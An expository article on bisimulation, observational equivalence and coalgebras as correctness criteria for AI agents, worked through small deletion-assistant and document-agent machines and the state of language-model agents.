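# Bisimulation and observational equivalence as correctness criteria for AI agent behaviour

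## Agents as machines with states, inputs and outputs

Bisimulation is a relation between the states of machines. Two states are bisimilar when each can match every step the other takes, and the resulting states can keep matching each other in the same way. Two whole systems are observationally equivalent, a related notion, when no permitted observer can tell them apart. Both concepts belong to process algebra, the mathematical study of programs that run at the same time and exchange messages, and both define precisely what it means for two systems to behave the same.

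A developer who rewrites an AI agent's control program, moves the agent to another server or compresses its model wants to know whether it still does what it did before. Testing it on sample conversations can't fully establish this. A proof could, but it requires a mathematical description of the agent, usually as a machine that receives an input, gives an output and changes its state.

### A deletion assistant

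*Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (2025) defines a Mealy machine as a set of states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, an initial state and two functions. The transition function δ maps the current state and an input to the next state, and the output function λ maps the same pair to an output. Earlier inputs can affect the machine's behaviour only through its current state.

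For example, an assistant P deletes a file after a confirmation. It starts in state p0. Its inputs are r (a request to delete), y (yes) and n (no), and its outputs are ask, delete and noop (do nothing).

| State | On r | On y | On n |
|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | ask, go to p1 | noop, stay in p0 | noop, stay in p0 |
| p1 | ask, stay in p1 | delete, go to p0 | noop, go to p0 |

The input sequence r, y produces the outputs ask, delete. The sequence r, n, y produces ask, noop, noop, because the refusal returns P to p0, where a later yes deletes nothing.

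The behaviour of a state is a function from input histories to outputs. For a state s and a history w, δ processes every input except the last, starting from s, and λ then gives the output for the state reached and the last input. P is in p1 exactly when its latest input was r, so starting from p0 the output is ask if the history ends in r, delete if it ends in r, y, and noop otherwise. Starting from p1, the output is the same for every history except the single input y, which gives delete instead of noop. Both states move to the same successor on every input, so no later output can differ. They still have different behaviours, because on the single input y, P deletes a file from p1 but not from p0.

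*Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) uses nearly the same definition for Moore machines, which attach an output to each state instead of each step. In its definition, the behaviour of a state maps an input word to the whole word of outputs, which carries the same information.

The three inputs are already an abstraction. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* models this with a function *see*, which maps states of the environment to percepts, the signals that reach the agent. His example is a thermostat in a world with two facts, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is prime minister. The thermostat senses only the first, so the four environment states produce two percepts. For P, somebody has to decide that "yes" and "go ahead" both count as y, and how to treat "yes, but not the photos". Anything proved about P holds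 only given those decisions.

Wooldridge first defines a "standard agent", which has no explicit state, as a function from sequences of environment states to actions. He then adds internal states, a function *next* that updates them and a function *action* that maps the updated state to an action. He observes that every agent with state has a behaviourally equivalent standard agent, which can be constructed as above by running *next* along the percepts and applying *action* at the end. Conversely, a standard agent can always be given states by using the percept history itself as the state, though this requires infinitely many states, while P has only two.

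### Several possible next steps

δ and λ allow exactly one step for each state and input. An agent with a language model inside may have several. Suppose a hesitant version of P sometimes responds to y in p1 by asking again. No output function can describe that, but a labelled transition system can. It consists of a set of states, a set of labels and a set of triples (state, label, state), each of which records one possible step. Viroli and Omicini (2002), in *Specifying Agent Observable Behaviour*, use such systems for agents and read a triple as the statement that the agent *possibly* performs the labelled action and moves to the new state.

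For P, a label can pair an input with an output, so the step from p0 to p1 is labelled r/ask. The hesitant version has two steps from p1 on the input y. The step y/delete leads to p0, and y/ask leads back to p1. Its behaviour assigns a set of outputs to each history, and the set for the history r, y is {delete, ask}. The triples record which steps are possible but not how often they occur, so a version that asks again once in a thousand conversations has the same transition system as one that does so every second time.

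### Equivalence in one environment and in all

Wooldridge also defines when two agents behave the same. He models an environment as a function *env* that maps the current environment state and the agent's action to the set of possible next states. A history is an alternating sequence of environment states and actions in which the agent chooses each action and *env* allows each next state. The set hist(ag, env) contains all histories of agent ag in environment env. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent with respect to *env* if and only if they have the same set of histories in *env*, and behaviourally equivalent without qualification if and only if this holds for every environment.

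Two agents that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. For example, we can compare P with a memoryless assistant with a single state that always answers r with ask, y with delete and n with noop. The environment states are the inputs r, y and n.

- If the first input is r and y can follow only the action ask, the two assistants have exactly the same histories.
- If the first input is y, P gives noop and the memoryless assistant gives delete.

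An evaluation with well-behaved users, who say yes only when the assistant has just asked, would never separate the two.

Two deterministic agents can be compared across all environments by comparing their behaviour functions, which give the output after each input history. If the functions are the same, the agents have the same set of histories in every environment. If their outputs differ after some input history w, their sets of histories differ in an environment that starts with the first input of w and may then send any input at any time, because that environment permits w. This equivalence ignores anything the environment cannot receive as an action, such as the time the agent took.

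Small changes in the definition affect which agents count as equivalent. In *Logic for Multiagent Systems*, lecture notes based on Wooldridge's later textbook, Leuştean (2024) lets environments depend on the whole past and counts only completed runs, those in which the agent or the environment has stopped. Two agents that never stop in a given environment therefore have no completed runs there and count as equivalent in it, whatever they do. Requiring equivalence in all environments fixes this, because some environments end the run just after the agents diverge.

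Some agents receive a record of their own past actions as part of their input. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls two such agents "traditionally equivalent" if they agree on every record that is possible for one of them, meaning every record whose earlier actions that agent would have chosen. They may disagree on all other records. For example, a transcript in which a request is answered with noop is impossible for P. A language-model agent can still receive an impossible transcript if another program edits the conversation before the model reads it, and traditional equivalence does not guarantee that the two agents will agree on that transcript.

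### Behaviour and structure

Different machines can produce the same behaviour. In Wooldridge's scheme, the agent first updates its state and then chooses its action based on the new state. A machine of this kind needs three states to produce P's behaviour, one for each of the outputs ask, delete and noop. The input r always leads to the ask state, and n always leads to the noop state. The input y leads from the ask state to the delete state, and from any other state to the noop state. If it starts in the noop state, this machine gives the same outputs as P after every history, but it has a different number of states and different transitions between them.

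The undated essay *Behavior versus structure* illustrates the distinction with x + x and 2x, which compute the same function differently, and with quicksort and bubblesort, which sort the same lists by different procedures. Every computable function can be computed by infinitely many algorithms. Running time and description length are properties of the algorithm, not of the function. The essay argues that structure, rather than behaviour, is what matters for safety, because agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure does.

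This seems right as an argument about evidence, but it is weaker as an argument against using behaviour as a standard of comparison. Behaviour as defined above already includes the outputs for histories that nobody has tried, so two machines with equal behaviour functions cannot differ on any of them. Examining a machine's structure is often how one finds out what its behaviour function is. For example, P's table shows that no history ending in n, y leads to a deletion, which no finite set of transcripts could show.

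Viroli and Omicini object on different grounds to pure black-box descriptions, which characterise a component only by its admissible interaction histories. They find these unsatisfying for agents, whose interactions depend on internal deliberation and which may ignore a request. They also consider a complete white-box description unrealistic for complex or legacy systems. Their grey box models the part of the agent that handles interaction and abstracts from the rest. A black-box description can accommodate dependence on internal state, since P's behaviour also depends on its state and the function from histories captures it. The advantage of the grey box is that the description is manageable. However, Viroli and Omicini use "observable behaviour" to include the dynamics of the modelled part, so two agents with identical outputs could differ in their observable behaviour.

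### What belongs to the state of a language-model agent

An agent's state is everything inside it that can affect its present or future outputs. P's state is one bit. Listing everything in the state of an agent built on a language model takes more care.

The weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay constant through a deployment, so one can treat them as part of the machine's description. They become part of its state when a comparison spans a model update. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, chatbots appear to remember because the surrounding software feeds earlier output back in through the prompt. The conversation is therefore stored in the context, the text that the model reads on each call.

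*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines the agent state as the interaction history, truncated or summarised to fit the context window. This definition is too narrow for an agent with persistent memory. *Memorix* (2026) describes agents that see only the names and descriptions of their skills (stored instructions for particular tasks) until a tool call fetches the full text, and that see a workspace file only when they open it. A change to an unopened file leaves the next prompt unchanged but may alter an action ten turns later, so the file is part of the agent's state. Tool state, such as the working directory of an open shell, is included for the same reason.

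Where to draw the boundary of the agent is partly a choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, represent the state of an agentic system as a tuple of goal, conversation history, memory, available tools and environment information, which includes databases and the clock. For a claim about the agent alone, a shared database is better treated as outside the agent, with its contents as inputs. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, draws the boundary further in, leaving the language model outside. His "agentic machine" has a set of states, a function from states to prompts, and a deterministic function from a state and a model completion to the next state. Completions are the machine's inputs and prompts are its outputs, so a proof about the machine covers the control program for any completion the model returns.

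Sampling adds to the agent's state the current state of the pseudo-random generator, which starts from a seed and advances with each draw. Hydari and Iqbal show that one model call is a deterministic function once the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the generator state and the numerical environment are fixed. Without the generator state, the same call is a draw from a probability distribution. Both models of the agent are legitimate, but they support different claims. If the state includes the generator, two copies of one agent with different seeds can count as inequivalent, which few people would want.

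*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) takes the state of a language model to be its activations, the intermediate results of its computation. In exact arithmetic, the weights and the tokens read would determine the activations, so they would add no information. But computers round, and servers commonly store the activations for the start of one prompt and reuse them for the next, so reused activations can differ from recomputed ones. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on eighty multi-turn tool-use episodes, with a decoder that always takes the likeliest token, a fixed seed and one request at a time. Repeated runs without reuse produced identical tokens in all ten configurations, but outputs with reuse diverged from those of full recomputation. For Qwen2.5-7B on the llama.cpp engine, this happened in 37.4 percent of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5 percent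 with four-bit weights. When the experimenters restored the cache to its earlier contents, repeated runs with reuse no longer differed from one another. In those tests, the server was therefore a deterministic machine whose state included the cache, which is not part of any request. A companion test on single-turn mathematics problems found no detectable net change in accuracy, so an average score would not have revealed the difference.

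Some influences on an agent's output fall outside any sensible boundary around the agent. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the same prompt can yield different tokens when it runs alone and when it is batched with other users' requests, even at temperature zero, because batching changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One can model those requests as a hidden input or allow several possible next steps, but the agent's output is no longer a function of its own conversation alone.

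In principle all this still resembles P. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is computationally equivalent to a finite state machine. But the machine's table would be too large to write out, since Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000. Anyone claiming that a real assistant "is" P has to group a vast number of contexts under p0 and p1, then show that the assistant behaves the same way in every context within a group.

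### Three questions about correctness

Viroli and Omicini note that observable histories serve both to state that two processes are equivalent and to assess whether an implementation conforms to a specification. People conflate these two uses, and also confuse them with a separate question about the specification itself.

Whether two states are equivalent depends only on the machines, and neither the equivalence nor its proof involves what anyone wants the machines to do. For example, P in state p0 is equivalent to the three-state machine in its noop state. We can prove such equivalences with bisimulation or with an adequacy theorem, which lets us infer observational equivalence from equal mathematical meanings.

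Judging whether an implementation meets a specification requires a standard. Leuştean formalises one as a function that marks each run 1 (acceptable) or 0 (unacceptable), and distinguishes between having only acceptable runs, having at least one, and having some probability of success. Suppose every run must satisfy the specification "delete only if the input just before the confirmation was a request". P meets it in every environment, while the memoryless assistant meets it only among well-behaved users. A machine that always outputs noop also meets it, but is equivalent to neither P nor the memoryless assistant, so a specification can admit many behaviours.

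Whether the specification is the right one depends on what people want. After the inputs r, r, y, P deletes, and the specification allows this. If the two requests concerned different files, the user may have lost the wrong one, but neither P nor the specification can represent the difference, because r does not identify the file. A proof that P is equivalent to another machine, or that it meets the rule, would still be valid if the wrong file had been deleted. Leuştean remarks that people do not think in numerical utilities and find it hard to specify tasks that way.

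## When two agent states are bisimilar

Suppose a developer rewrites the deletion assistant P so that repeated requests alternate between two storage slots. The new machine, Q, needs three states because it must track which slot holds the pending request.

| State | On r | On y | On n |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | ask, go to q1 | noop, stay in q0 | noop, stay in q0 |
| q1 | ask, go to q2 | delete, go to q0 | noop, go to q0 |
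| q2 | ask, go to q1 | delete, go to q0 | noop, go to q0 |

The developer wants to know whether Q, started in q0, always gives the same outputs as P, started in p0. Sample histories are not enough to settle this, but the developer can settle it with a bisimulation, which takes nine comparisons.

### Checking one step from each pair

For two deterministic machines with the same inputs and outputs, a bisimulation is a relation R between their states with the following property. Whenever R relates s to t, then for every input i

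- s and t give the same output on i, and
- R also relates the state that follows s on i to the state that follows t on i.

States s and t are bisimilar, written s ∼ t, if some bisimulation relates them. Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker (2025) illustrate this in *Kleene Algebra* with coffee machines, where pressing the same button in two related states must pour the same coffee and lead to two states that are also related.

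To prove that p0 and q0 are bisimilar, we write down a relation that contains (p0,q0) and check a single step from each pair in it. The relation {(p0,q0), (p1,q1)} fails at (p1,q1) on the input r. Both machines output ask, but P stays in p1 while Q moves to q2, and the relation does not contain (p1,q2). Adding that pair gives a relation with three pairs. The next table shows the output both machines give and the pair of states they reach, for each pair and input.

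| Pair | On r | On y | On n |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p0,q0) | ask, (p1,q1) | noop, (p0,q0) | noop, (p0,q0) |
| (p1,q1) | ask, (p1,q2) | delete, (p0,q0) | noop, (p0,q0) |
| (p1,q2) | ask, (p1,q1) | delete, (p0,q0) | noop, (p0,q0) |

The outputs agree in all nine cells, and no cell leads outside the three pairs, so the relation is a bisimulation and p0 ∼ q0. Sangiorgi (2012) builds several worked proofs in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* this way, starting with too few pairs and adding those that the checks show are missing.

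This style of proof, called coinduction, is sound even though it looks circular. The pair (p0,q0) passes only because (p1,q1) is in the relation, and vice versa. But any mismatch would have to appear at some particular step, and the check covers every step that the two machines can reach together. An inductive proof could not work like this because it has to start from base cases. Mennicke (2025), in *Bisimilarity and All That*, shows the problem with defining the equivalence by plain recursion, so that two states are equivalent when each can match the other's steps and reach equivalent states. Unless some states have no steps at all, the recursion has no base case. P and Q accept another input in every state, so it would never end. The definition above avoids the problem because we supply the whole relation first and then check it.

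The method also works when there are too many states to list. Suppose an assistant T's state is the entire sequence of inputs so far, as when a chatbot's software stores the conversation. T answers r with ask and n with noop. It answers y with delete if the stored sequence ends in r, and with noop otherwise. Let R relate p1 to every sequence that ends in r, and p0 to every other sequence, including the empty one. After an input r, the new sequence ends in r and P is in p1. After y or n, the new sequence does not end in r and P is in p0. The outputs agree in each case, so p0 is bisimilar to T's empty sequence. Six checks (two kinds of pair and three inputs) are enough to cover infinitely many pairs.

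If a real assistant replaced T, the output check would be the difficult part. T follows a written rule on y, but nobody has such a rule for a language model's outputs across all contexts that end in a request.

### Matching steps as a game

An agent with several possible next steps needs a slightly different definition. On a labelled transition system, R is a bisimulation if the following two conditions hold whenever R relates s to t.

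- For every step from s to some s′ with label a, there is a step from t to some t′ with the same label a, and R relates s′ to t′.
- For every step from t to some t′ with label a, there is a step from s to some s′ with the same label a, and R relates s′ to t′.

Sangiorgi states this definition for a single system, but it also applies to two systems, because two systems side by side form one larger system. If each label pairs an input with an output and each state has exactly one step per input, the two conditions reduce to the definition for deterministic machines.

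The conditions require that some step with the same label lead to a related state, not that every such step does. Sangiorgi sets the stricter version as an exercise. For example, a forgetful assistant might answer r with ask but sometimes fail to store the request. Its r/ask step then leads either to a state in which y deletes the file or back to one in which y does nothing. Under the stricter version, the assistant's initial state would not be equivalent to itself, because its two r/ask steps lead to states that are not equivalent.

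One can also describe bisimilarity as a game between an attacker, who tries to show that two states differ, and a defender, who tries to show that they do not. In each round, the attacker takes a step from either state. The defender must then take a step with the same label from the other state, and the game continues from the two states they reach. A player who cannot move loses, and the defender wins if the game goes on forever.

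Noll and Thiemann (2025) give the theorem that connects the game to the definition. Two states are bisimilar if and only if the defender has a strategy that wins however the attacker plays. If they are not bisimilar, the attacker has a strategy that wins however the defender plays. The equivalence is easy to prove. If a bisimulation contains the starting pair, the defender can answer every attack with a move that leads to a pair in the same bisimulation, and so never gets stuck. Conversely, the pairs from which the defender can always win form a bisimulation, because the defender can answer every attack from such a pair with a move that leads to another such pair.

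P's initial state is not bisimilar to that of the hesitant assistant, which sometimes responds to a confirmation by asking again. The attacker first plays r/ask from P's initial state, and the defender has to answer with r/ask. The attacker then switches to the hesitant assistant and plays y/ask. P can only answer y with delete, so the defender loses. If the attacker had to make every move on P's side, the defender would win, because the hesitant assistant can do everything P does. This one-way relation is called simulation.

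### Why there is a largest bisimulation

Two machines can have many bisimulations between them. The empty relation is always one, since it contains no pairs to check. The largest is bisimilarity, the relation ∼. It contains every bisimulation by definition, so it remains to show that it is one itself. Suppose s ∼ t and s has a step to s′. Some bisimulation R relates s to t, so t has a step with the same label to a state t′, and R relates s′ to t′. Since R is a bisimulation, s′ ∼ t′. The same argument works for steps from t.

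It is also an equivalence relation, and Sangiorgi proves each property by exhibiting a suitable relation:

- Reflexivity holds because the identity relation is a bisimulation, as every step matches itself.
- Symmetry holds because reversing every pair in a bisimulation merely swaps the two conditions.
- For transitivity, suppose R₁ relates s to t and R₂ relates t to u. Let R relate s to u whenever there is such a t in between. A step from s has a match from t, and that step has a match from u. R relates the states at the two ends, so R is a bisimulation.

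A single bisimulation need not be an equivalence relation. The three pairs above, for example, relate states of P only to states of Q. But bisimilarity is an equivalence relation, so p1 ∼ q1 and p1 ∼ q2 together imply q1 ∼ q2. The developer could therefore merge Q's two waiting states without changing its behaviour.

If the developer had already known that q1 and q2 were bisimilar, the first guess would have been enough. Sangiorgi describes a relaxed condition, "bisimulation up to ∼", which lets one replace the states reached with bisimilar states before checking whether the pair is in the relation. From (p1,q1), the input r leads to (p1,q2). Replacing q2 with q1 gives (p1,q1), which is in the guess. On larger machines, this can let the developer leave many pairs out of the relation.

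For a relation R, let F(R) be the set of all pairs of states in which each state can match every step of the other and reach a pair in R. A bisimulation is a relation R that is contained in F(R). Noll and Thiemann characterise bisimilarity as the greatest fixed point of F, the largest relation with F(R) = R. Because P and Q always accept another input, the empty relation is also a fixed point of F, so the smallest fixed point would be useless for comparing them.

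This fixed-point reading came from David Park. Robin Milner had published simulation, the one-way relation, in 1971. Sangiorgi, in a later history quoted in *where simulation came from* (2025), credits Milner with decisive progress towards bisimulation during the 1970s. Milner's book *A Calculus of Communicating Systems* defined the equivalence of processes in stages. All processes are equivalent at stage 0. Two processes are equivalent at stage n+1 if each can match the other's steps and reach processes that are equivalent at stage n. They are equivalent outright if they are equivalent at every stage.

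Park stayed in Milner's house during a sabbatical in Edinburgh in 1980 and 1981. Alcatel-Lucent's *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (2011) reproduces a recollection that Park came down to breakfast after reading the book and objected that the relation was not a maximal fixed point. Two agents illustrate the gap he had found. Agent A begins with a step labelled "start", in which it privately picks a number, and then retries a task that many times and stops. Agent B can do the same, but its start step can also lead to retrying forever. The two are equivalent at every stage n, because A can match B's endless retrying up to that stage by picking a number larger than n. They are not bisimilar, because A eventually stops whatever number it picks, while B can retry forever. The gap can arise only when a state has infinitely many possible steps with the same label, so it does not affect P, Q or the hesitant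 assistant.

The slides *some remarks on bisimulation and coinduction* credit Park with the fixed-point reading, and Milner with the proof technique and an equivalence that one can check locally. Sangiorgi (2011), in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*, recounts that modal logicians and set theorists discovered bisimulation at roughly the same time as computer scientists.

### Finding a fault by partition refinement

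Now suppose the developer makes a mistake and builds a machine Q* with states q0′, q1′ and q2′. Its table is the same as Q's, except that in the third state, q2′, the input n produces delete instead of noop. A user who asks twice for a file to be deleted and then refuses will still lose it.

The shortest experiment that exposes the fault is r, r, n. P responds with ask, ask, noop, and Q* responds with ask, ask, delete. The only faulty entry is in q2′, which takes two requests to reach from q0′, so the fault can't appear before the third input. Q* would therefore pass a test suite that tried all twelve histories of one or two inputs. Of the 27 histories with three inputs, only r, r, n exposes the fault.

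Partition refinement finds such faults automatically and proves equivalence when there are none. It starts with all states of both machines in one block and splits blocks until no more splits are needed. The first round separates states that give different outputs on some input. Each later round separates states that some input sends to different blocks of the previous round.

| After round | P and Q | P and Q* |
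|---|---|---|
| 0 | {p0, p1, q0, q1, q2} | {p0, p1, q0′, q1′, q2′} |
| 1 | {p0, q0}, {p1, q1, q2} | {p0, q0′}, {p1, q1′}, {q2′} |
| 2 | no change | {p0, q0′}, {p1}, {q1′}, {q2′} |
| 3 | finished | {p0}, {q0′}, {p1}, {q1′}, {q2′} |

For P and Q, round 1 separates the idle states from the waiting states. In round 2, r leads from all five states into the waiting block, and y and n lead from all five into the idle block, so neither block splits. The two blocks are therefore the classes of bisimilar states. Merging each class into one state gives P with its states renamed.

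For P and Q*, round 1 puts q2′ in its own block because only q2′ outputs delete on n. Round 2 separates p1 from q1′ because r leads from p1 back to p1 but from q1′ to q2′. Round 3 separates the initial states, p0 and q0′, because r leads from p0 to p1 but from q0′ to q1′. Listing the input that caused each separation, from round 3 back to round 1, gives the experiment r, r, n.

The fault takes three inputs and three rounds to show up because two states of deterministic machines are in the same block after round k exactly when their outputs agree on every history of at most k inputs. The rounds are also the stages of Milner's definition. Each round that changes anything adds at least one block. With five states in total, at most four rounds can do this, so any two states that differ do so within four inputs.

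For labelled transition systems with several possible next steps, the procedure separates two states if one has a step with some label into a given block and the other has no such step. Let n be the number of states and m the number of steps. The algorithm of Kanellakis and Smolka takes a block, scans for steps that lead into it, and splits the other blocks accordingly. There are at most n − 1 splits and each takes O(m) time, so the running time is O(nm). Paige and Tarjan reduced this to O(m log n). When a block splits, their algorithm rescans only the steps into the smaller part. A state can end up in the smaller part at most log₂ n times, since its block shrinks by at least half each time.

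The difference hardly matters for P and Q, with five states and fifteen steps. For a control program with a million states and ten million steps, the two bounds are about 10¹³ and 2 × 10⁸ operations, ignoring constant factors. Both algorithms need an explicit list of states and steps, so they can handle an agent's control program if it is finite and of moderate size, but not the contexts of its language model.

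### Machines as coalgebras

One can pack a Mealy machine's functions λ and δ into a single function t that maps each state to a function from inputs to pairs, each consisting of an output and a next state. For P, t(p1)(y) = (delete, p0). If X is the set of states, B the set of inputs and C the set of outputs, then in the notation of Kappé and colleagues

t : X → (C × X)^B.

A coalgebra is a set X of states together with a function from X to a set F(X) built from X, where F is a functor that describes the type of machine. For labelled transition systems, each element of F(X) is a set of pairs, each made up of a label and a next state. Because F can vary, theorems about coalgebras apply to many types of machine.

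A homomorphism from one machine to another is a function f on states that preserves outputs and next states. If x gives output c on input b and moves to x′, then f(x) must give c on b and move to f(x′). Mapping q0 to p0 and both q1 and q2 to p1 is a homomorphism from Q to P. There is no homomorphism from P to Q, because it would have to map p1 to a waiting state that r leaves unchanged, and Q has no such state. Kappé and colleagues give two machines, a cycle of two states and a cycle of three, with no homomorphism in either direction even though all five states behave alike. Showing that such states are equivalent therefore requires relations, not just functions.

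In coalgebraic terms, a relation R between the states of two machines is a bisimulation if one can turn R into a machine of the same type, with pairs as states, so that both projections (take the left state, take the right state) are homomorphisms. The table of nine checks for P and Q is the transition table of such a machine. Keeping only the left or right state of each pair in the table gives the transitions of P or Q, respectively.

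Some types of machine have a final coalgebra, which is a machine of that type into which every other has exactly one homomorphism. Mealy machines have one, and its states are all functions from non-empty input histories to outputs. On input b, the state s outputs s(b) and moves to the state s_b, where s_b(w) = s(bw), so s_b gives the outputs that s would give after receiving b.

Let β₀ be the behaviour of p0 and β₁ the behaviour of p1. As a state of the final coalgebra, β₀ outputs ask on r and moves to β₁, the function that sends each history w to β₀(rw). The final coalgebra thus contains a copy of P whose two states are β₀ and β₁.

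The homomorphism into the final coalgebra must send each state to its behaviour. Since it preserves outputs, the function it assigns to a state is fixed on histories of length one. It also preserves next states, so the function's value on a longer history bw must equal the value on w of the function assigned to the next state after b. Repeating this step shortens the history to a single input, so every value is determined. The homomorphism sends p0 and q0 to β₀, and p1, q1 and q2 to β₁, but it sends q0′ to a function that gives delete on r, r, n.

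Two states are behaviourally equivalent if this homomorphism sends them to the same element. For Mealy machines, this means exactly that their outputs agree on every history. Abramsky (2018), in *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems*, likewise says that final coalgebras identify states exactly when their observable behaviour is the same, and that bisimulation there becomes equality.

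Finality also implies that bisimilar states are behaviourally equivalent. Let R be a bisimulation between two machines, viewed as a machine whose states are pairs. Mapping each pair to the behaviour of its left state gives a homomorphism from R to the final coalgebra, and so does mapping it to the behaviour of its right state. There is only one homomorphism from R to the final coalgebra, so the two maps are equal and the states in each pair are behaviourally equivalent. This argument works for every type of machine that has a final coalgebra.

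A coalgebra's type determines what counts as behaviour. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) gives the extreme case of closed systems, which have states and transitions but no inputs or outputs. Their final coalgebra has a single element, so all states of all such systems are behaviourally equivalent.

### When behavioural equivalence and bisimilarity diverge

Conversely, behaviourally equivalent states of a Mealy machine are always bisimilar. Kappé and colleagues prove this for every type of machine whose functor is "kernel-compatible". Roughly, this means that whenever merging some states makes two one-step descriptions the same, the two can be combined into one description over pairs of states that were merged with each other. Mealy machines meet this condition because one can pair up the two next states for each input.

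It can fail for other types. Zarrad and Gumm, in *Transitivity and Difunctionality of Bisimulations*, give an example with machines that have an output of 0 or 1 in each state and at most three possible next states. With the states renamed, it is this:

| State | Output | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | a, b, c |
| b | 0 | b, c, d |
| c | 1 | a, b, c |
| d | 1 | b, c, d |

Merging a with b into a state A, and c with d into a state B, gives a two-state machine in which both A and B can move to A or B. Merging is a homomorphism, so a and b are behaviourally equivalent. For them to be bisimilar, the pair (a,b) would need a set of next pairs that covers a, b and c on the left and b, c and d on the right, with equal outputs in each pair. On the left, a and b can only be paired with b, and c must be paired with both c and d. This gives four pairs, (a,b), (b,b), (c,c) and (c,d), but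 a machine of this type may have only three next states, so a and b are not bisimilar in the coalgebraic sense.

The plain step-matching definition for labelled transition systems would count a and b as bisimilar, since each can match every step of the other. The problem arises because the relation itself is required to obey the limit of three.

Transitivity also fails. The state a is bisimilar to A, because the three pairs (a,A), (b,A) and (c,B) suffice, and b is bisimilar to A through (b,A), (c,B) and (d,B), but a and b are not bisimilar. The earlier proof of transitivity composes two relations through a middle state, and here the composition needs a fourth pair. Behavioural equivalence, which Zarrad and Gumm call observational equivalence, is always transitive, and for this reason they consider it the more useful notion in many cases.

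They also recall exactly when the problem disappears. Every relation that arises from merging states by a homomorphism is a bisimulation if and only if the functor "weakly preserves kernel pairs", which is the same requirement as kernel-compatibility. Ordinary transition systems meet it, and so do the deterministic, nondeterministic and probabilistic machines in *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*. For agents modelled with one of these types, either bisimilarity or behavioural equivalence will do. For a custom type, such as one with a hard limit on the number of alternatives, it is safer to define sameness as behavioural equivalence and use bisimulations only to prove it.

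## Why bisimilar states behave alike, and when the converse fails

The finality argument showed that bisimilar states of a Mealy machine give the same outputs on every history. A proof by induction is more elementary and also covers agents with several possible next steps. The converse holds for deterministic agents but fails for some nondeterministic ones, and a user can encounter the difference.

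### Bisimilar states have the same traces

In a labelled transition system, a trace of a state s is a finite sequence of labels that the system can produce by taking steps from s. Every state has the empty sequence as a trace. Two states are trace equivalent if they have the same traces.

If s ∼ t, then every trace of s is also a trace of t. The proof is by induction on trace length and covers all bisimilar pairs at once.

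- The only trace of length 0 is the empty sequence, which t also has.
- Suppose the claim holds for traces of length n, and let s have a trace of length n + 1, made up of a label a followed by a sequence w. Then s has a step labelled a to some state s′ that has the trace w. Since s ∼ t, t has a step labelled a to some t′ with s′ ∼ t′. By the induction hypothesis w is a trace of t′, so a followed by w is a trace of t.

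Bisimilarity is symmetric, so every trace of t is also a trace of s. The hypothesis has to cover all bisimilar pairs because the rest of the interaction starts from a new pair. For example, along the trace r/ask, r/ask, y/delete, P and Q start at (p0,q0), move through (p1,q1) and (p1,q2), and return to (p0,q0).

The proof also shows that whatever state s reaches along a trace, t can reach a bisimilar state along the same trace. The same actions are therefore possible next from both reached states. Trace equivalence alone does not guarantee this.

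### When traces are enough

An agent is deterministic if no state has steps with the same label to two different states. Trace equivalent states of deterministic agents are bisimilar, because the relation that pairs states with the same traces is a bisimulation.

Suppose R relates s to t, and s has a step labelled a to s′. Then a is a trace of s and hence of t, so t has a step labelled a to some t′. If w is a trace of s′, then a followed by w is a trace of s and therefore of t. The only step of t labelled a leads to t′, so w is a trace of t′. Likewise, every trace of t′ is a trace of s′, so R relates s′ to t′. The same argument applies to steps from t.

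For deterministic agents, trace equivalence, bisimilarity and the many equivalences in between all coincide, so there is no need to choose among them. A bisimulation between two such agents proves only that they have the same traces.

An agent can make random choices and still be deterministic in this sense, as long as an observer can tell from each visible step which state follows. The hesitant assistant is deterministic because its two steps on y have different labels, so the output shows which one it took. The forgetful assistant is not deterministic, because it answers r with ask whether or not it has stored the request. An agent that writes to its memory and never reports whether the write succeeded is also not deterministic, for the same reason.

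### A choice that traces miss

Let A and B now be two document agents (not the retrying agents that illustrated Park's objection).

| State | Possible steps |
|---|---|
| A | open, go to A1 |
| A1 | save or discard, then stop |
| B | open, go to B1 or B2 |
| B1 | save, then stop |
| B2 | discard, then stop |

Both agents have the same four traces: the empty sequence, open, open followed by save, and open followed by discard. But after opening the document, A accepts either save or discard, whereas B chooses one when it opens the document and accepts only that one. A user who wants to discard the document may therefore find that B accepts only save.

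No bisimulation relates A to B. Such a relation would have to pair A1 with B1 or B2, but B1 has no discard step and B2 has no save step. Logs of a thousand sessions could still look the same for both agents if they omit what users tried and failed to do. Such a log would record "open" both when B got stuck and when A's user walked away.

### Hennessy-Milner logic

Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner devised a small logic whose formulas can express what an agent could do at each point, as well as what it did. Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker (2026), in *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*, define its formulas by the grammar

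φ ::= true | false | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨a⟩φ | [a]φ

where a is any label. The formula ⟨a⟩φ holds in a state if some step labelled a leads to a state in which φ holds. The formula [a]φ holds if every step labelled a leads to such a state, which is trivially the case when there are no steps labelled a. So ⟨discard⟩true means that discarding is possible, and [discard]false means that it is impossible.

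The formula

[open]⟨discard⟩true

separates A from B. It requires that the user can discard the document however the opening went, which is true of A and false of B. By contrast, ⟨open⟩⟨discard⟩true holds for both agents, because it requires only that some way of opening allows discarding. Formulas built from nothing but true and ⟨a⟩ each assert that a certain trace exists, so trace equivalent states always agree on them.

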